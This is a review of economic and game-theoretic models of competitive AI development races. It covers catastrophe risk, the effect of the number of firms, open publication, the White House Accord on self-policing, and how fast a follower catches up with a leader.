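*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models a race in which each player decides how tightly to restrict its own technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, but a catastrophe happens if the least restricted version crosses an unknown threshold. A player that is more careful than its rivals therefore lowers its own chance of winning without making anyone safer. In equilibrium, all players loosen their restrictions to the same level, and the player that values winning most determines how loose that level can be.

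With *N* equal players, the benefit of loosening restrictions slightly is proportional to (*N* − 1)/*N*². That is 0.25 for two players, 0.16 for five and 0.09 for ten, because a small advantage is less likely to decide the winner when there are many rivals. As long as winning is worth less than avoiding a catastrophe, players are most reckless when there are two of them. A single developer would be safer than any of these contests.

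The disagreement comes partly from what the players compete over. In the 2026 model, firms compete to reach AGI first, while in Polborn's earlier model every player ends up with a product and they compete over whose is strongest. These models indicate only the direction of the effect, not how many percentage points of risk a new competitor would add to an actual takeoff. Gan estimates the size of the effect by fitting a race between three companies to a full takeoff period.

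*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a "suicide region", a set of conditions in which competitors invest and deploy as fast as possible despite a negative expected return. In the model, a higher risk of catastrophe enlarges this region instead of making developers stop racing.

### Deciding when to stop

Whether danger discourages racing depends partly on whether stopping would end the danger. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms whose technology advances at a constant speed until they stop for good. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. A disaster would permanently end both firms' profits.

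In the basic model, danger comes only from pushing the most advanced technology further, so all of the danger is step hazard. Once both firms stop, they can use what they have built without risk. When the firms are level, each weighs the hazard of advancing against the growth in its profits. If another month of progress would raise all future profits by 5 percent and carry a 3 percent chance of disaster, a firm that ignored its rival's response would continue. It would stop once the hazard exceeded the growth in profits.

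Fudenberg and Koh prove that the race goes no further than the point at which a firm left racing alone would stop, provided each firm can see at once when the other stops. Past that point, each firm knows that if it stops, the other will follow. The race goes at least as far as the point at which a firm would stop if its rival had never made any progress.

The gap between the limits can make a large difference to the chance of disaster. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's illustrative cases, the hazard starts at 0.2 per unit of time and grows at a rate of 0.4, which puts the lower limit at about 1.9 units of time and the upper limit at about 3.5. The chance of disaster is 44 percent by the lower limit and 78 percent by the upper one. In the equilibrium they calculate for this case, both firms go all the way to the upper limit. Perfect visibility therefore prevents an endless race but still allows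 a very dangerous one.

If a firm learns of its rival's stop only after a delay, the first to stop loses ground and remains exposed to danger in the meantime. If the delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which both firms race forever and disaster is certain, although there are others in which they stop. In the example for this part of the model, the endless race is an equilibrium only if the delay averages more than 15 units of time, while a continuing race would bring disaster after one unit on average. The threshold is this high because the firms are patient and would profit greatly from a joint stop. With shorter delays, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium of this example, but each would still prefer the other to stop first.

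That fairly hopeful result requires each firm to be certain that the other is rational. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that a rival might be a type that never stops, whatever happens. With the same illustrative values and an average delay of two units of time, the outcome depends on how likely each firm thinks it is that its rival is rational:

- Below about 9 percent, every equilibrium is a race to disaster.
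- Between about 9 and 17 percent, rational firms may stop immediately or race forever. Both are equilibria.
- Above about 17 percent, two rational firms become increasingly unlikely to race forever. At 50 percent, the chance is at most about 4 percent.

These thresholds look low, but they apply only when both firms are rational. If each of the two firms has a 90 percent chance of being rational, the chance that at least one is not is still 19 percent. An irrational firm would never stop, so disaster would eventually follow.

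Faster monitoring can make cooperation harder. Suppose each firm thinks its rival has about an 8 percent chance of being rational. Both firms can stop immediately if the average delay in learning that a rival has stopped is longer than about 2.3 units of time. If the delay is between roughly 0.6 and 2.3 units, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. News then arrives quickly enough for a firm to keep racing until it confirms that its rival has stopped, and if both firms do this, neither stops. With even shorter delays, stopping first becomes worthwhile because a rational rival will follow almost at once.

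In Fudenberg and Koh's basic model, a higher hazard at every level of technology makes firms stop sooner. They also consider a hazard that remains after the firms stop, which corresponds to state hazard. Raising this hazard by the same amount at every level prolongs the race, because the firms already expect to lose what they have and a little extra danger deters them less. A severe but constant danger would not stop the race at all, since a firm would face it whether or not it continued. Warnings that existing AI is very dangerous might therefore do less to slow competing firms than evidence that the next generation would be much worse.

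These results also depend on firms being unable to resume racing once they stop. If they could, threats to do so might lead them to stop earlier or race longer, as in repeated games of restraint.

### How people behave in a simplified race

Equilibrium models describe players who calculate correctly and expect their rivals to do the same. Han and colleagues instead used evolutionary models of AI races, in which players tend to copy strategies that earn more than their own. These models show which behaviours would spread through a population, and how incentives or regulation could make unsafe development more or less common.

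Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, compare a model of this kind with real people's choices. They paired participants recruited online and asked each to play a company in a technology race. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also immediately earned a player 2.4 points against a Safe opponent and 2 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe.

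The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But a winner who had played Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the fraction of the winner's choices that were Unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Players could see each other's progress, past choices and accumulated risk.

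The main analysis covers 2,888 choices that 338 people in 172 pairs made from the second round onwards. Participants chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent when it was 60 or 90 percent. Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that people would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60 percent, and that a person's general attitude to risk would help predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers added the 10 percent group later, and its difference from the other two was only just statistically significant.

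The rules of the game may explain why the maximum risk mattered so little. In a race of nine rounds, the average length the rules imply, two players who always choose Safe each get 9 points from the rounds and half the prize, for a total of 59. If one of them instead plays Unsafe once, that player wins by half a step. The chance of a setback is only a ninth of the maximum, so that player's expected payoff is about 103 points in the 60 percent group and 99 in the 90 percent group. The temptation to edge ahead is therefore almost the same in both groups. But if both players always choose Unsafe, they expect only 27 points each in the first group and 7 in the second.

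Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that players responded to their opponents. In the simpler regressions, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were more than twice as high if the opponent had chosen Unsafe in the previous round. The effect was smaller and just missed statistical significance in the regression they had planned in advance, which accounts for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. Some of the apparent response may therefore reflect differences between pairs.

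The evidence that falling behind makes people more reckless, as the paper's title claims, is weaker. In one regression, if both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each step a player fell behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third. This effect was barely statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when the researchers left out players' first-round choices. After a player's own Unsafe choice, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction. The simpler regressions did not show that falling behind made people more reckless either. The experiment suggests that falling behind may matter in some situations, but to establish the effect, researchers would have to predict it in advance and test it in a new study.

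The evolutionary model has four strategies: always Safe, always Unsafe, and two that copy the opponent's last move, one starting with Safe and the other with Unsafe. When players strongly favour successful strategies, always Unsafe does best at a maximum risk of 10 percent, starting Unsafe and then copying does best at 60 percent, and starting Safe and then copying does best at 90 percent. The model fits the experiment better when players imitate success only weakly and often try strategies at random. It reproduces the broad pattern across the three groups, but other explanations could also account for that pattern.

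The experiment also differs from a race towards catastrophe because the setback hurts only the winner who took the risk, so a player who stays Safe can never suffer one. Caution gives no such protection in a shared catastrophe, which removes one reason to be careful. But people might hesitate more if their gamble could ruin someone else, or if they stood to lose far more than a few pounds. We cannot tell from the experiment which effect would be stronger.

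The experiment also cannot show that competition itself makes people take more risk, because every participant had a rival and the same prize for winning. A direct test would compare people developing alone with people in a race, and one player's setback would wipe out both players' earnings.

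## How much competition adds to risk: a three-company model

Gan estimates how much competition adds to risk by putting three identical companies into the takeoff described above, which lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. Each company trains its own AI on its own compute. It chooses a fixed share of that compute for research, sets aside another 5 percent for safety research, and uses the rest to serve customers. A catastrophe caused by any one company ruins all three.

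If there is no catastrophe, each company has a business of equal value, and one of them also wins a prize for commercial leadership. Gan makes the prize worth three times as much as each business, so it is half of the industry's total value. Arriving first helps a company win the prize but doesn't guarantee it, since customers may switch to a later model. A one-year head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 2.5, so a company that is a year ahead of two tied rivals wins the prize 55 percent of the time.

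### When a racing company accepts a month of delay

The value of a month, *V*, is the reduction in cumulative hazard when all three companies cut back their research enough to arrive one month later. At full speed *V* is 0.083, or 8.3 percent a month, which would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 73 percent. A month's pause at the start reduced the hazard more (by 0.117) because cutting back research throughout the takeoff adds some of the extra time late, when waiting is more dangerous.

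If only one of *N* companies slows down, its month of delay cuts the total hazard by *V*/*N*, because its AI accounts for 1/*N* of the industry's hazard. With three companies, *V*/*N* is about 2.75 percent, and the company's chance of getting through the takeoff rises by the same proportion, from 25.0 to 25.7 percent.

The delay costs the company in two ways. Money that comes a month later is worth less by the discount rate *r*, which Gan sets at 0.25 percent a month. The company's chance of winning the prize also drops, from 33.3 to about 31.7 percent. Since the prize is worth three times its business, its expected payoff falls from 2 to 1.95 times the value of the business, a loss of 2.5 percent. The total cost is 2.75 percent, so at full speed the company has no reason to go either faster or slower.

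The general formula for the loss from the prize is *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*/*N*. Here *κ* measures how much a head start matters (each month multiplies the odds against a rival by e^*κ*), and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's total value. A company accepts one more month of delay if

*V*/*N* ≥ *r* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*/*N*,

or, multiplying through by *N*,

*V* ≥ *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*.

With *N* = 3, *r* = 0.0025, *κ* = 0.075 and *π* = 0.5, the right-hand side is 0.0075 + 0.075, or about 8.3 percent a month, which Gan calls the racing hurdle.

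If a common rule makes all three companies arrive a month later, hazard falls by the full *V*. No company falls behind the others, so the only loss is from discounting. The hurdle is therefore *r*, or 0.25 percent a month, about one thirty-third of the hurdle when they race.

The companies slow down until *V* falls to the hurdle. In the baseline, *V* falls as research slows, because a slower takeoff builds up more safety knowledge, so another month adds less. A low hurdle therefore means a much slower takeoff.

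### The outcomes

Under the common rule that maximises the companies' joint payoff, the takeoff lasts 69 months and the probability of catastrophe is 6 percent. Capability research gets only 0.06 percent of compute, but the companies still finish because their compute grows nearly 2,900-fold during the takeoff.

This rule is best for the companies but not for everyone, because their joint payoff leaves out two effects on other people. Customers would gain from better AI, which favors going faster, and a catastrophe would harm everybody else, which favors going slower.

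A government worried about a foreign rival might not allow anything like 69 months. If the common rule may delay arrival by at most 12 months, the best constant research share is 7.7 percent. The takeoff then lasts 30 months and the risk is 47 percent. That removes 28 percentage points of risk, compared with 69 points without the deadline. So even if the companies cooperated perfectly, a foreign deadline would eliminate more than half of the reduction in risk.

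### The contest and the ignored hazard

Racing companies have two reasons to go faster than the industry as a whole would choose. Each wants to win the prize before its rivals do, although some company will win it however fast they all go. Each also ignores the losses its own AI could cause its rivals, which economists call an externality. The racing hurdle is 8.3 percent, of which 7.5 percentage points come from competing for the prize, 0.5 from ignoring rivals' possible losses and 0.25 from discounting.

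Gan then removes these causes one at a time. Gan removes the contest by giving the prize to a company chosen by lottery, and removes the ignored hazard by having each company count the harm its own AI could do to all three.

| What drives the companies | Hurdle per month | Research share | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest and ignored hazard (racing) | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
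| Contest only | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Ignored hazard only | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The risk is 75 percent when the companies race and 6 percent under the common rule, a gap of 69 points. The share of that gap due to the contest depends on which change is made first. Removing the contest first lowers the risk to 12 percent, which closes 63 points, or 91 percent of the gap. If the companies start counting the whole hazard first, the risk falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest then closes the remaining 27 points, or 39 percent of the gap. The average of the two shares is 65 percent.

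The order in which the two causes are removed matters because they multiply each other. A company that counts a third of the damage gives every benefit of speed three times the weight it should have, which raises the contest's 2.5 percent to 7.5 percent. Removing either cause also removes this extra effect, so the effect is attributed to whichever cause is removed first. Policymakers may find it more useful to know that fixing either problem alone would close more than half of the gap.

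The contest matters less when the takeoff is less dangerous. Gan refits the model with a full-speed risk of 25 percent and finds a racing hurdle of only 1.7 percent a month. A common rule lowers the risk to 3.8 percent, a gap of 21 points. Removing the contest closes 69 percent of that gap if it is the first cause removed and 20 percent if it is the second, an average of 44 percent. By that average, the ignored hazard accounts for more of the gap than the contest does.

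### What the fitted race assumes

The racing speed is an input to this model. Gan assumes that racing companies put half their compute into capability research, then picks the value of *κ* that makes them choose to do so. The contest therefore accounts for whatever part of the racing hurdle discounting and the ignored hazard don't. Its large share follows from this procedure and is not evidence about real companies.

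The fit also can't separate the size of the prize from the importance of a head start, because only the product *κπ* affects the hurdle. Halving the prize's share of the industry's value and doubling *κ* would leave the companies racing at the same speed.

The results depend heavily on *κ* if the model isn't refitted. At half the fitted value, companies put 8 percent of compute into research, take about 29 months and face a 49 percent risk. At twice the fitted value, they put in 95 percent, the most the model allows, and finish in under 15 months with an 81 percent risk. Nobody has measured *κ* for the AI industry. Racing is much more dangerous than a common rule in all these cases, but how much more is uncertain.

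The model shows that discounting and the ignored hazard can't explain why companies that expect a 75 percent chance of catastrophe would race fast. Together, these two factors would justify refusing to wait another month only if that month were worth less than 0.75 percent, and it is worth 8.3 percent.

But real executives may think the danger is much lower. If companies believe the full-speed risk is below about 11.8 percent, they would put more than half their compute into research even if speed did nothing to help them win the prize. At a risk of 10 percent, a month's delay is worth only 0.63 percent when half of compute goes to research, which is below the 0.75 percent hurdle. A race between companies that think catastrophe is unlikely could therefore look the same from outside as a race for an enormous prize. Better evidence of danger might slow the first race but would do less to slow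 the second.

### More companies

A new competitor's effect on the race depends on whether it adds danger of its own. Gan first holds the industry's total hazard fixed at any given research share and divides it equally among the companies. Each company then considers a smaller part of the hazard and has more rivals to take the prize from, so the hurdle rises with every new company.

Alternatively, each company can have a fixed hazard equal to a third of the baseline total. Adding a fourth company then raises the industry's total hazard even if no company changes speed. The table applies Gan's formulas to both cases, with the prize still worth three times as much as each company's business.

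| Companies | Hurdle with total hazard fixed | Research share | Probability of catastrophe | Hurdle with hazard fixed per company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 53% | 7.5% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 75% | 8.3% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 81% | 8.0% |
| 5 | 12.5% | 95% | 81% | 7.5% |

The research shares and probabilities assume that total hazard is fixed. If each company adds its own hazard, the hurdle is highest with three companies. As more companies join, each has a smaller chance of winning a prize that is a smaller share of the industry's value, so it gains less by speeding up, much as in Polborn's model.

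Total risk still rises with the number of companies in the cases Gan calculates, from one company to five. If every company kept its research share at 50 percent, the risk would be 60 percent with two companies and 84 percent with four. They would in fact go a little slower, which lowers both figures somewhat, but the extra hazard from a fourth company outweighs this slowing.

These results assume that every new company has as much compute as the others already have. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues instead divided a fixed pool of resources among more companies. Their model is closer to splitting up an existing company, while Gan's is closer to a newcomer buying its own data centres.

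### Open publication

The contest exists because companies keep their discoveries private. Gan considers an idealized form of open source, in which every company immediately publishes its capability findings and all three work from the same research.

A company that did more research would then bring every company's arrival forward equally, so it would gain no lead and its chance of winning the prize would stay at one in three. It would also take the whole hazard into account. If it does a third of the research, it accounts for a third of the total effect on the shared hazard and a third of the total effect on its own arrival date. The thirds cancel, so the company weighs the whole value of a month against the discount rate, as a common rule would. The companies slow to an average research share of 0.06 percent.

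In the model, sharing discoveries makes each unit of research go further, but it also gives companies less reason to do as much research. As a result, sharing doesn't speed everyone up in the model, contrary to the usual expectation.

Real releases fall short of this ideal. A company that publishes after a delay keeps a head start in the meantime, which brings back part of the contest. Companies would also have a strong reason to do extra research in private, since a secret advance could give them a lead. Publication therefore needs enforcement almost as much as a limit on research does. Gan's model also leaves out foreign rivals, who can read published findings too. Sharing findings only with domestic companies would require some way to keep them from reaching foreign rivals.

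Disclosing how much compute goes to safety is a different policy from sharing discoveries. It might help a regulator check whether a company is honoring a promise, but the company's discoveries stay private, so it keeps the advantage of making them first.

### Safety effort and faster racing

When safety improves, racing companies use some of the improvement to go faster. Gan raises the safety share for all three companies and lets them choose their research share again, keeping the rest of the model unchanged.

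| Safety share | Research share when racing | Risk when racing | Risk under a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 59% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

Raising safety effort to five times the usual level cuts risk by about 21 points, while a shared rule at the usual level cuts it by 69. When the companies put a quarter of their compute into safety, they put all the rest into research and leave none for customers.

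The companies speed up because more safety knowledge leaves less hazard for another month of delay to reduce. The racing hurdle is still 8.3 percent, so at the old pace another month's delay no longer looks worthwhile. The companies also speed up if safety research becomes more productive. If each month of it yields 25 percent more, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent at an unchanged speed. But the companies raise their research share to 61 percent, so the risk falls only to 66 percent. Across the improvements that Gan tests, faster racing cancels 26 to 34 percent of the gain. Stafford and colleagues found a stronger effect, in which a modest safety advance could increase the total risk.

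Everyone is worse off when safety research is less productive. If it yields three quarters as much as in the baseline, racing companies go as fast as they can and the risk of catastrophe reaches 89 percent. If it achieved nothing, even a common rule would not slow the companies down.

Gan has to fix the safety share in advance because the model leaves out the revenue companies earn from customers during the takeoff. Without that revenue, a company free to choose would move all its customer compute into safety. Real companies need the revenue, and including it in the model could slow the race, because research takes chips away from paying customers, or speed it up, because better AI attracts more customers.

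Gan's model also fixes the safety share, so competition raises risk only through speed. This leaves out the main danger in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where teams win by skipping precautions. If racing companies would also cut their safety budgets, a common rule that protected those budgets could have a benefit larger than 69 points.

### One company's restraint

If one company alone adopts the common rule's research share of 0.06 percent, its two rivals cut theirs a little, from 50 to 35 percent, and the total risk falls from 75 to 57 percent. That is 27 percent of the reduction the same limit would achieve if it bound all three. A milder limit achieves a similar proportion. If one company cuts its research share to 10 percent, the risk falls to 68 percent, compared with 52 percent if all three do.

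The rivals slow down because the cautious company has almost dropped out of the contest. Each rival now has nearly an even chance of winning, so it has more to lose in a catastrophe and slightly less to gain from another month's lead. Under Gan's formulas, their hurdle falls from 8.3 percent a month to about 7.5.

This response depends on the size of the prize. When one company slows down slightly, its rivals also slow down if the prize is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times the value of each business, and speed up if it is less. With three companies the threshold is three, the ratio Gan assumes, so a very small slowdown would leave the rivals' speed unchanged.

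A company that holds back alone lowers its own expected payoff. If each business is worth 1 and the prize is worth 3, Gan's payoff formula gives the following results for the figures above. When all three companies race, each has a 25 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe and collects an average of 2 if it does, so its expected payoff is 0.48 after discounting. Under a common rule, each company can expect about 1.6. A company that adopts the limit alone can expect about 0.38, because its chance of winning the prize falls to around 1 percent, while each of its rivals can expect about 1.0.

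Everyone would therefore be better off under a common rule, but no company wants to slow down first. A voluntary promise to keep to the common speed would also fail. At that speed, another month of delay is worth only 0.25 percent, far below the racing hurdle, so any company could gain by speeding up again.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues were more optimistic about a firm that commits to going slowly. In both models, rivals may slow down in response, but the models differ on whether they slow down enough for the cautious firm to benefit. Gan's companies can't change their research share during the race, so a company can't offer to stay slow only as long as its rivals do, or threaten to speed up again. They also start at the same level and learn nothing from each other's private work. A company with a large lead might give up less by slowing down.

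### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of its text. Each company promises four layers of controls and audits:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure that it does not hack into other systems
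- an internal team that checks the controls and makes sure the company fixes any problems
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports.

The companies also agree to meet regularly to update safety standards. According to the text, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

Axios summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (Basu 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*), but it has no legal force. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that it sets no penalties, assigns no federal agency to supervise it and doesn't specify what the auditors must test.

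The companies have since agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by the end of December 2026, and to set minimum standards for their controls by the end of January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026) reports that they will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. None of these commitments limits how fast a company develops its models.

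Gan therefore concludes that the accord would not slow the race. Each company would still choose its own research share and face the same hurdle of 8.3 percent a month. The audits could lower risk by making companies put more effort into safety, but the model suggests that the risk would fall only to about 54 percent even if every company spent a quarter of its compute on safety. Turning the four layers into law would make them compulsory, but each company would still choose its own speed. The companies might use the regular meetings to discuss a common limit, although antitrust law could make that difficult.

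This conclusion is a little too firm, because Gan does not model the audits. Good monitoring might catch a dangerous model that extra safety research would have missed. It could also slow a company down if the company kept its promise to fix every problem and some fixes took months, but the accord gives auditors no power to enforce that promise. The AI Futures Project's proposed risk cap goes further, because it would require a company with an unsafe model to wait.

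## How quickly a follower catches a leader that stops

A government that makes its own companies wait needs to know how long a foreign follower would take to catch up. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year, although the raw American lead is only four to eight months. Gan explains the difference with a formula for catch-up time. The same reasoning gives the slowest speed at which a leader can keep its lead.

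### Own research and diffusion

A follower's own research depends on its compute, staff and AI models, and would continue if the leader disappeared. Gan assumes that diffusion closes a fixed fraction of the capability gap each month, so it slows as the gap shrinks. In distillation, for example, a model trained on a stronger model's outputs has less to gain the closer it already is to the stronger model's level.

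Let *G* be the capability gap, *a* the speed of the follower's own research, and *δ* the fraction of the gap that diffusion closes each month. If the leader stops, the follower moves at speed *a* + *δG*, and the gap shrinks at the same rate:

d*G*/d*t* = −(*a* + *δG*).

Closing a small piece of the gap, d*G*, therefore takes d*G*/(*a* + *δG*) months. Adding up the pieces from the initial gap *G*₀ down to zero gives the catch-up time:

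T* = ∫ d*G*/(*a* + *δG*) = ln(1 + *u*)/*δ*, where *u* = *δG*₀/*a*.

The ratio *u* is the follower's progress from diffusion divided by its progress from its own research, measured at the moment the leader stops. Diffusion's share of the follower's total progress is *u*/(1 + *u*), so if *u* is 4, diffusion contributes 80 percent.

To compare this with the raw lead, suppose that the follower was keeping pace before the stop, so both were moving at speed *a* + *δG*₀. The leader then needed *G*₀/(*a* + *δG*₀) months to cover the gap, which is the raw lead. Dividing the catch-up time by it gives

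T*/raw lead = (1 + *u*) × ln(1 + *u*)/*u*.

For a follower that relies on almost no diffusion, this ratio is close to 1. It keeps its speed when the leader stops, so it closes a six-month gap in six months. The more a follower depends on diffusion, the more it slows down as it approaches the leader, and the higher the ratio.

### A six-month lead that takes a year to close

If the raw lead is 6 months and catching up takes 12 months, the ratio is 2 and *u* must be about 3.9. Diffusion then supplies about 80 percent of the follower's progress at the moment the leader stops, and closes about 13 percent of the remaining gap each month.

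Suppose the leader made one unit of progress a month before it stopped. The follower starts six units behind and at first moves at one unit a month, 0.8 from diffusion and 0.2 from its own research. After six months it is still about 1.9 units behind, and its speed has fallen to about 0.45 units a month. Closing the remaining gap takes another six months, and by the end all of the follower's progress comes from its own research.

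Gan derives the 80 percent from two judgments by the AI Futures Project, not from measurement. With a catch-up time of 12 months, diffusion's share is 94 percent if the raw lead is 4 months and 58 percent if the raw lead is 8 months. Gan also fits a fuller model in which the follower's own research speeds up as its compute grows and its models improve. That model gives a share of 81 percent, with diffusion closing 10.6 percent of the gap each month.

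In the fuller model, the follower's own research runs at only 13 percent of the leader's full speed at the same date and capability. The leader could reach that speed with 1.7 percent of its compute. This seems low for China. If the United States has nine times as much AI compute as China, as Parrack estimates, and both countries put the same fraction into research, then under Gan's square-root rule Chinese research would run at about a third of the American speed. Gan calculates how quickly a stronger follower would catch up if the raw lead stayed at six months.

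| Follower's own research, relative to the leader's | Diffusion's share of initial progress | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 81% | 12.0 months |
| 0.27 | 61% | 9.1 months |
| 0.42 | 41% | 7.6 months |
| 0.71 | none | 6.0 months |
| 1.00 | none | 4.4 months |

A follower with a third of the leader's research speed would fall between the second and third rows, so it would need eight or nine months instead of 12. The follower in the last row has as much compute as the leader. It makes the leader's last six months of progress in 4.4 months because compute has grown since the leader made that progress.

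### How slowly a leader can go

If the leader slows to speed *v* instead of stopping, the gap *G* changes at the rate *v* − *a* − *δG* and heads towards (*v* − *a*)/*δ*. When *v* is at least as large as *a*, the follower never overtakes, because it gains less from diffusion as it gets close and its own research moves no faster than the leader does. When *v* is smaller than *a*, the follower eventually overtakes unless the leader finishes the takeoff first.

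A leader that slows down can stay ahead but still lose time to respond. In the six-month example, a leader that halves its speed stays ahead indefinitely, but the gap shrinks from 6 units towards about 2.2. If the leader then had to stop completely, the follower would need only about seven months to catch up.

In Gan's fuller model, the leader can keep its lead with very little research, because it has to match only the follower's own research, which runs at 13 percent of full speed. By the square-root rule, that takes a research share of 50 percent × 0.131², or about 0.86 percent. In practice, 0.85 percent is just enough, because the follower draws level at month 46.9, when the leader completes the takeoff. If the leader's share is 0.5 percent, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months. The leader would lose its lead after about 13.6 months with a share of 0.06 percent, which is what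 three companies would choose under a common rule if they had no foreign rival.

A leader at 0.85 percent has almost no margin left by the end. A constant share of 2.5 percent would keep the catch-up time at 2.9 months or more, and 5 percent would keep it at 4.5 months or more. The minimum share rises with the square of the follower's research speed. For a follower with a third of the leader's speed, the same formula gives about 5.6 percent.

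### Ways to lengthen the catch-up time

A leader could try to slow the follower instead of moving faster. Chip controls reduce the follower's own research, while better security and safeguards against distillation reduce diffusion. Gan's formula implies that, for small changes, cutting the follower's own research by 1 percent lengthens the catch-up time by 1 percent of the raw lead, and cutting diffusion by 1 percent lengthens it by 1 percent of the difference between the catch-up time and the raw lead.

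With a 6-month raw lead and a 12-month catch-up time, cutting diffusion and cutting the follower's own research are equally effective, and a 10 percent cut in either adds about 0.6 months to the catch-up time. Cutting diffusion is about twice as effective as cutting research if the raw lead is 4 months, and about half as effective if it is 8 months. The AI Futures Project's range for the raw lead is therefore too wide to show which policy would work better.

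Gan also tries larger changes in the fuller model.

| Change to the follower | Catch-up time |
|---|---|
| None | 12 months |
| Growth of research capacity halved | 13.3 months |
| Own research 25 percent slower | 13.5 months |
| Diffusion rate halved | 14.9 months |

Of these changes, halving diffusion delays the follower's catch-up the most, but by less than three months, partly because a follower that copies more slowly stays further behind and so has more left to copy. Halving the growth of research capacity takes time to have an effect because it doesn't change the follower's current speed. After a year, the follower's capacity would be about 1.4 times its starting level instead of twice. The changes differ in size, and Gan does not estimate what any of them would cost.

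Catch-up time can also shrink while both sides are paused, because the follower's compute keeps growing. This affects whether rivals can keep an agreement.

### Leads in deployment and hardware

Gan treats the gap as a single quantity, but a country can lead in the quality of its AI, in how widely its economy uses it, or in the hardware to run it. In the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) models how these leads affect each other. In the model, two blocs compete using AGI that can do any job a human can. The gaps between them in technology, deployment, hardware and other capital together determine the gap in income per person.

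Let *q* be the technology gap and *z* the deployment gap, both measured as logarithms of ratios. Once the leader's initial head start has faded and if hardware is plentiful, the model reduces to

d*q*/d*t* = −*cq* + *βz*

d*z*/d*t* = −*sz* + *ρq*.

The two gaps would close by themselves at rates *c*, through imitation, and *s*, through markets filling up. The coefficient *β* measures how much a bloc learns from using AI widely, and *ρ* measures how much improvements in AI increase its use. If *c* and *s* are both positive, the gaps close when *cs* is greater than *βρ* and widen when *cs* is smaller.

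In one of Sytsma's examples, *c* = *s* = 0.25, *β* = 0.05 and *ρ* = 0.1. The follower catches up because the product of the closing forces, *cs* = 0.0625, is larger than the product of the widening forces, *βρ* = 0.005. In another example, *c* and *s* are 0.2 but *β* and *ρ* are 0.9. This makes *cs* 0.04 and *βρ* 0.81, so a temporary lead keeps growing even though technology spreads quickly. If AI improves itself strongly enough, *c* becomes negative and the technology gap widens on its own.

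Sytsma distinguishes four regimes, depending on whether hardware is plentiful or scarce and whether investment responds quickly or slowly. Scarce hardware limits how far the leader can expand its use of AI, which helps the follower at first. But the leader can spend its extra income on more hardware, and if it reinvests enough, the poorer follower can't overcome the shortage. Slow investment mostly delays the widening of the income gap.

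Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations, each covering 20 years, with randomly chosen inputs and head starts of 3 to 24 months. The gap eventually closes in about 21 percent of them. In about 51 percent, the leader's income reaches 100 times the follower's within the 20 years, and in the rest the blocs diverge more slowly. A longer head start makes the hundredfold gap more common but hardly changes how often the follower catches up.

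Self-improving AI is present in 96 percent of the hundredfold cases. This is weak evidence about how likely such an outcome is, because Sytsma drew *c* evenly from a range in which five eighths of the values represent self-improving AI, and any of those values makes the gap widen. The other 4 percent are more informative because they show that reinvestment in hardware can produce the same result without self-improvement.

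The simulations also test what a follower could do once the leader's income is five times its own. A medium-strength package of restrictions on the leader's chips, hardware expansion and technical progress prevents the hundredfold gap in 68 percent of the cases without self-improving AI, but in only 6 percent of those with it. Acting before that point works better in both groups.

Sytsma and Gan assume very different speeds of diffusion. At Sytsma's fastest setting, diffusion alone would halve the technology gap in about 2.3 years, while in Gan's fuller model it halves the capability gap in 6.5 months. Some of this difference is reasonable, because Sytsma's gap is in productivity across a whole economy and Gan's is in the capability of the most advanced models. A leader that paused capability research but kept serving customers might therefore lose its technical lead within a year but keep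 its lead in deployment and hardware for much longer.

Sytsma models competitive position and assumes that AGI works reliably. The model leaves out misalignment, misuse and loss of control, so it can't show whether a larger lead reduces the risk of catastrophe.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Independent measurements broadly support the AI Futures Project's figure of four to eight months for the raw lead. Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many benchmarks into one capability index, finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier.

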